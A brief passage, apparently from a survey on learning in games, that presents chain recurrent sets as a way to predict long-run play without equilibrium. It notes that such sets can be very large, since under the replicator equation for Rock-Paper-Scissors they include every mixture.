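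Another response is to predict long-run play with something other than equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, start from a learning rule and collect the joint policies to which it can return, given arbitrarily small nudges along the way. This set includes cycles as well as resting points, so it can describe rules that never settle. But the set depends on the learning rule and can be very large. Under the replicator equation, a population playing Rock-Paper-Scissors can return to every mixture, so the set excludes nothing.
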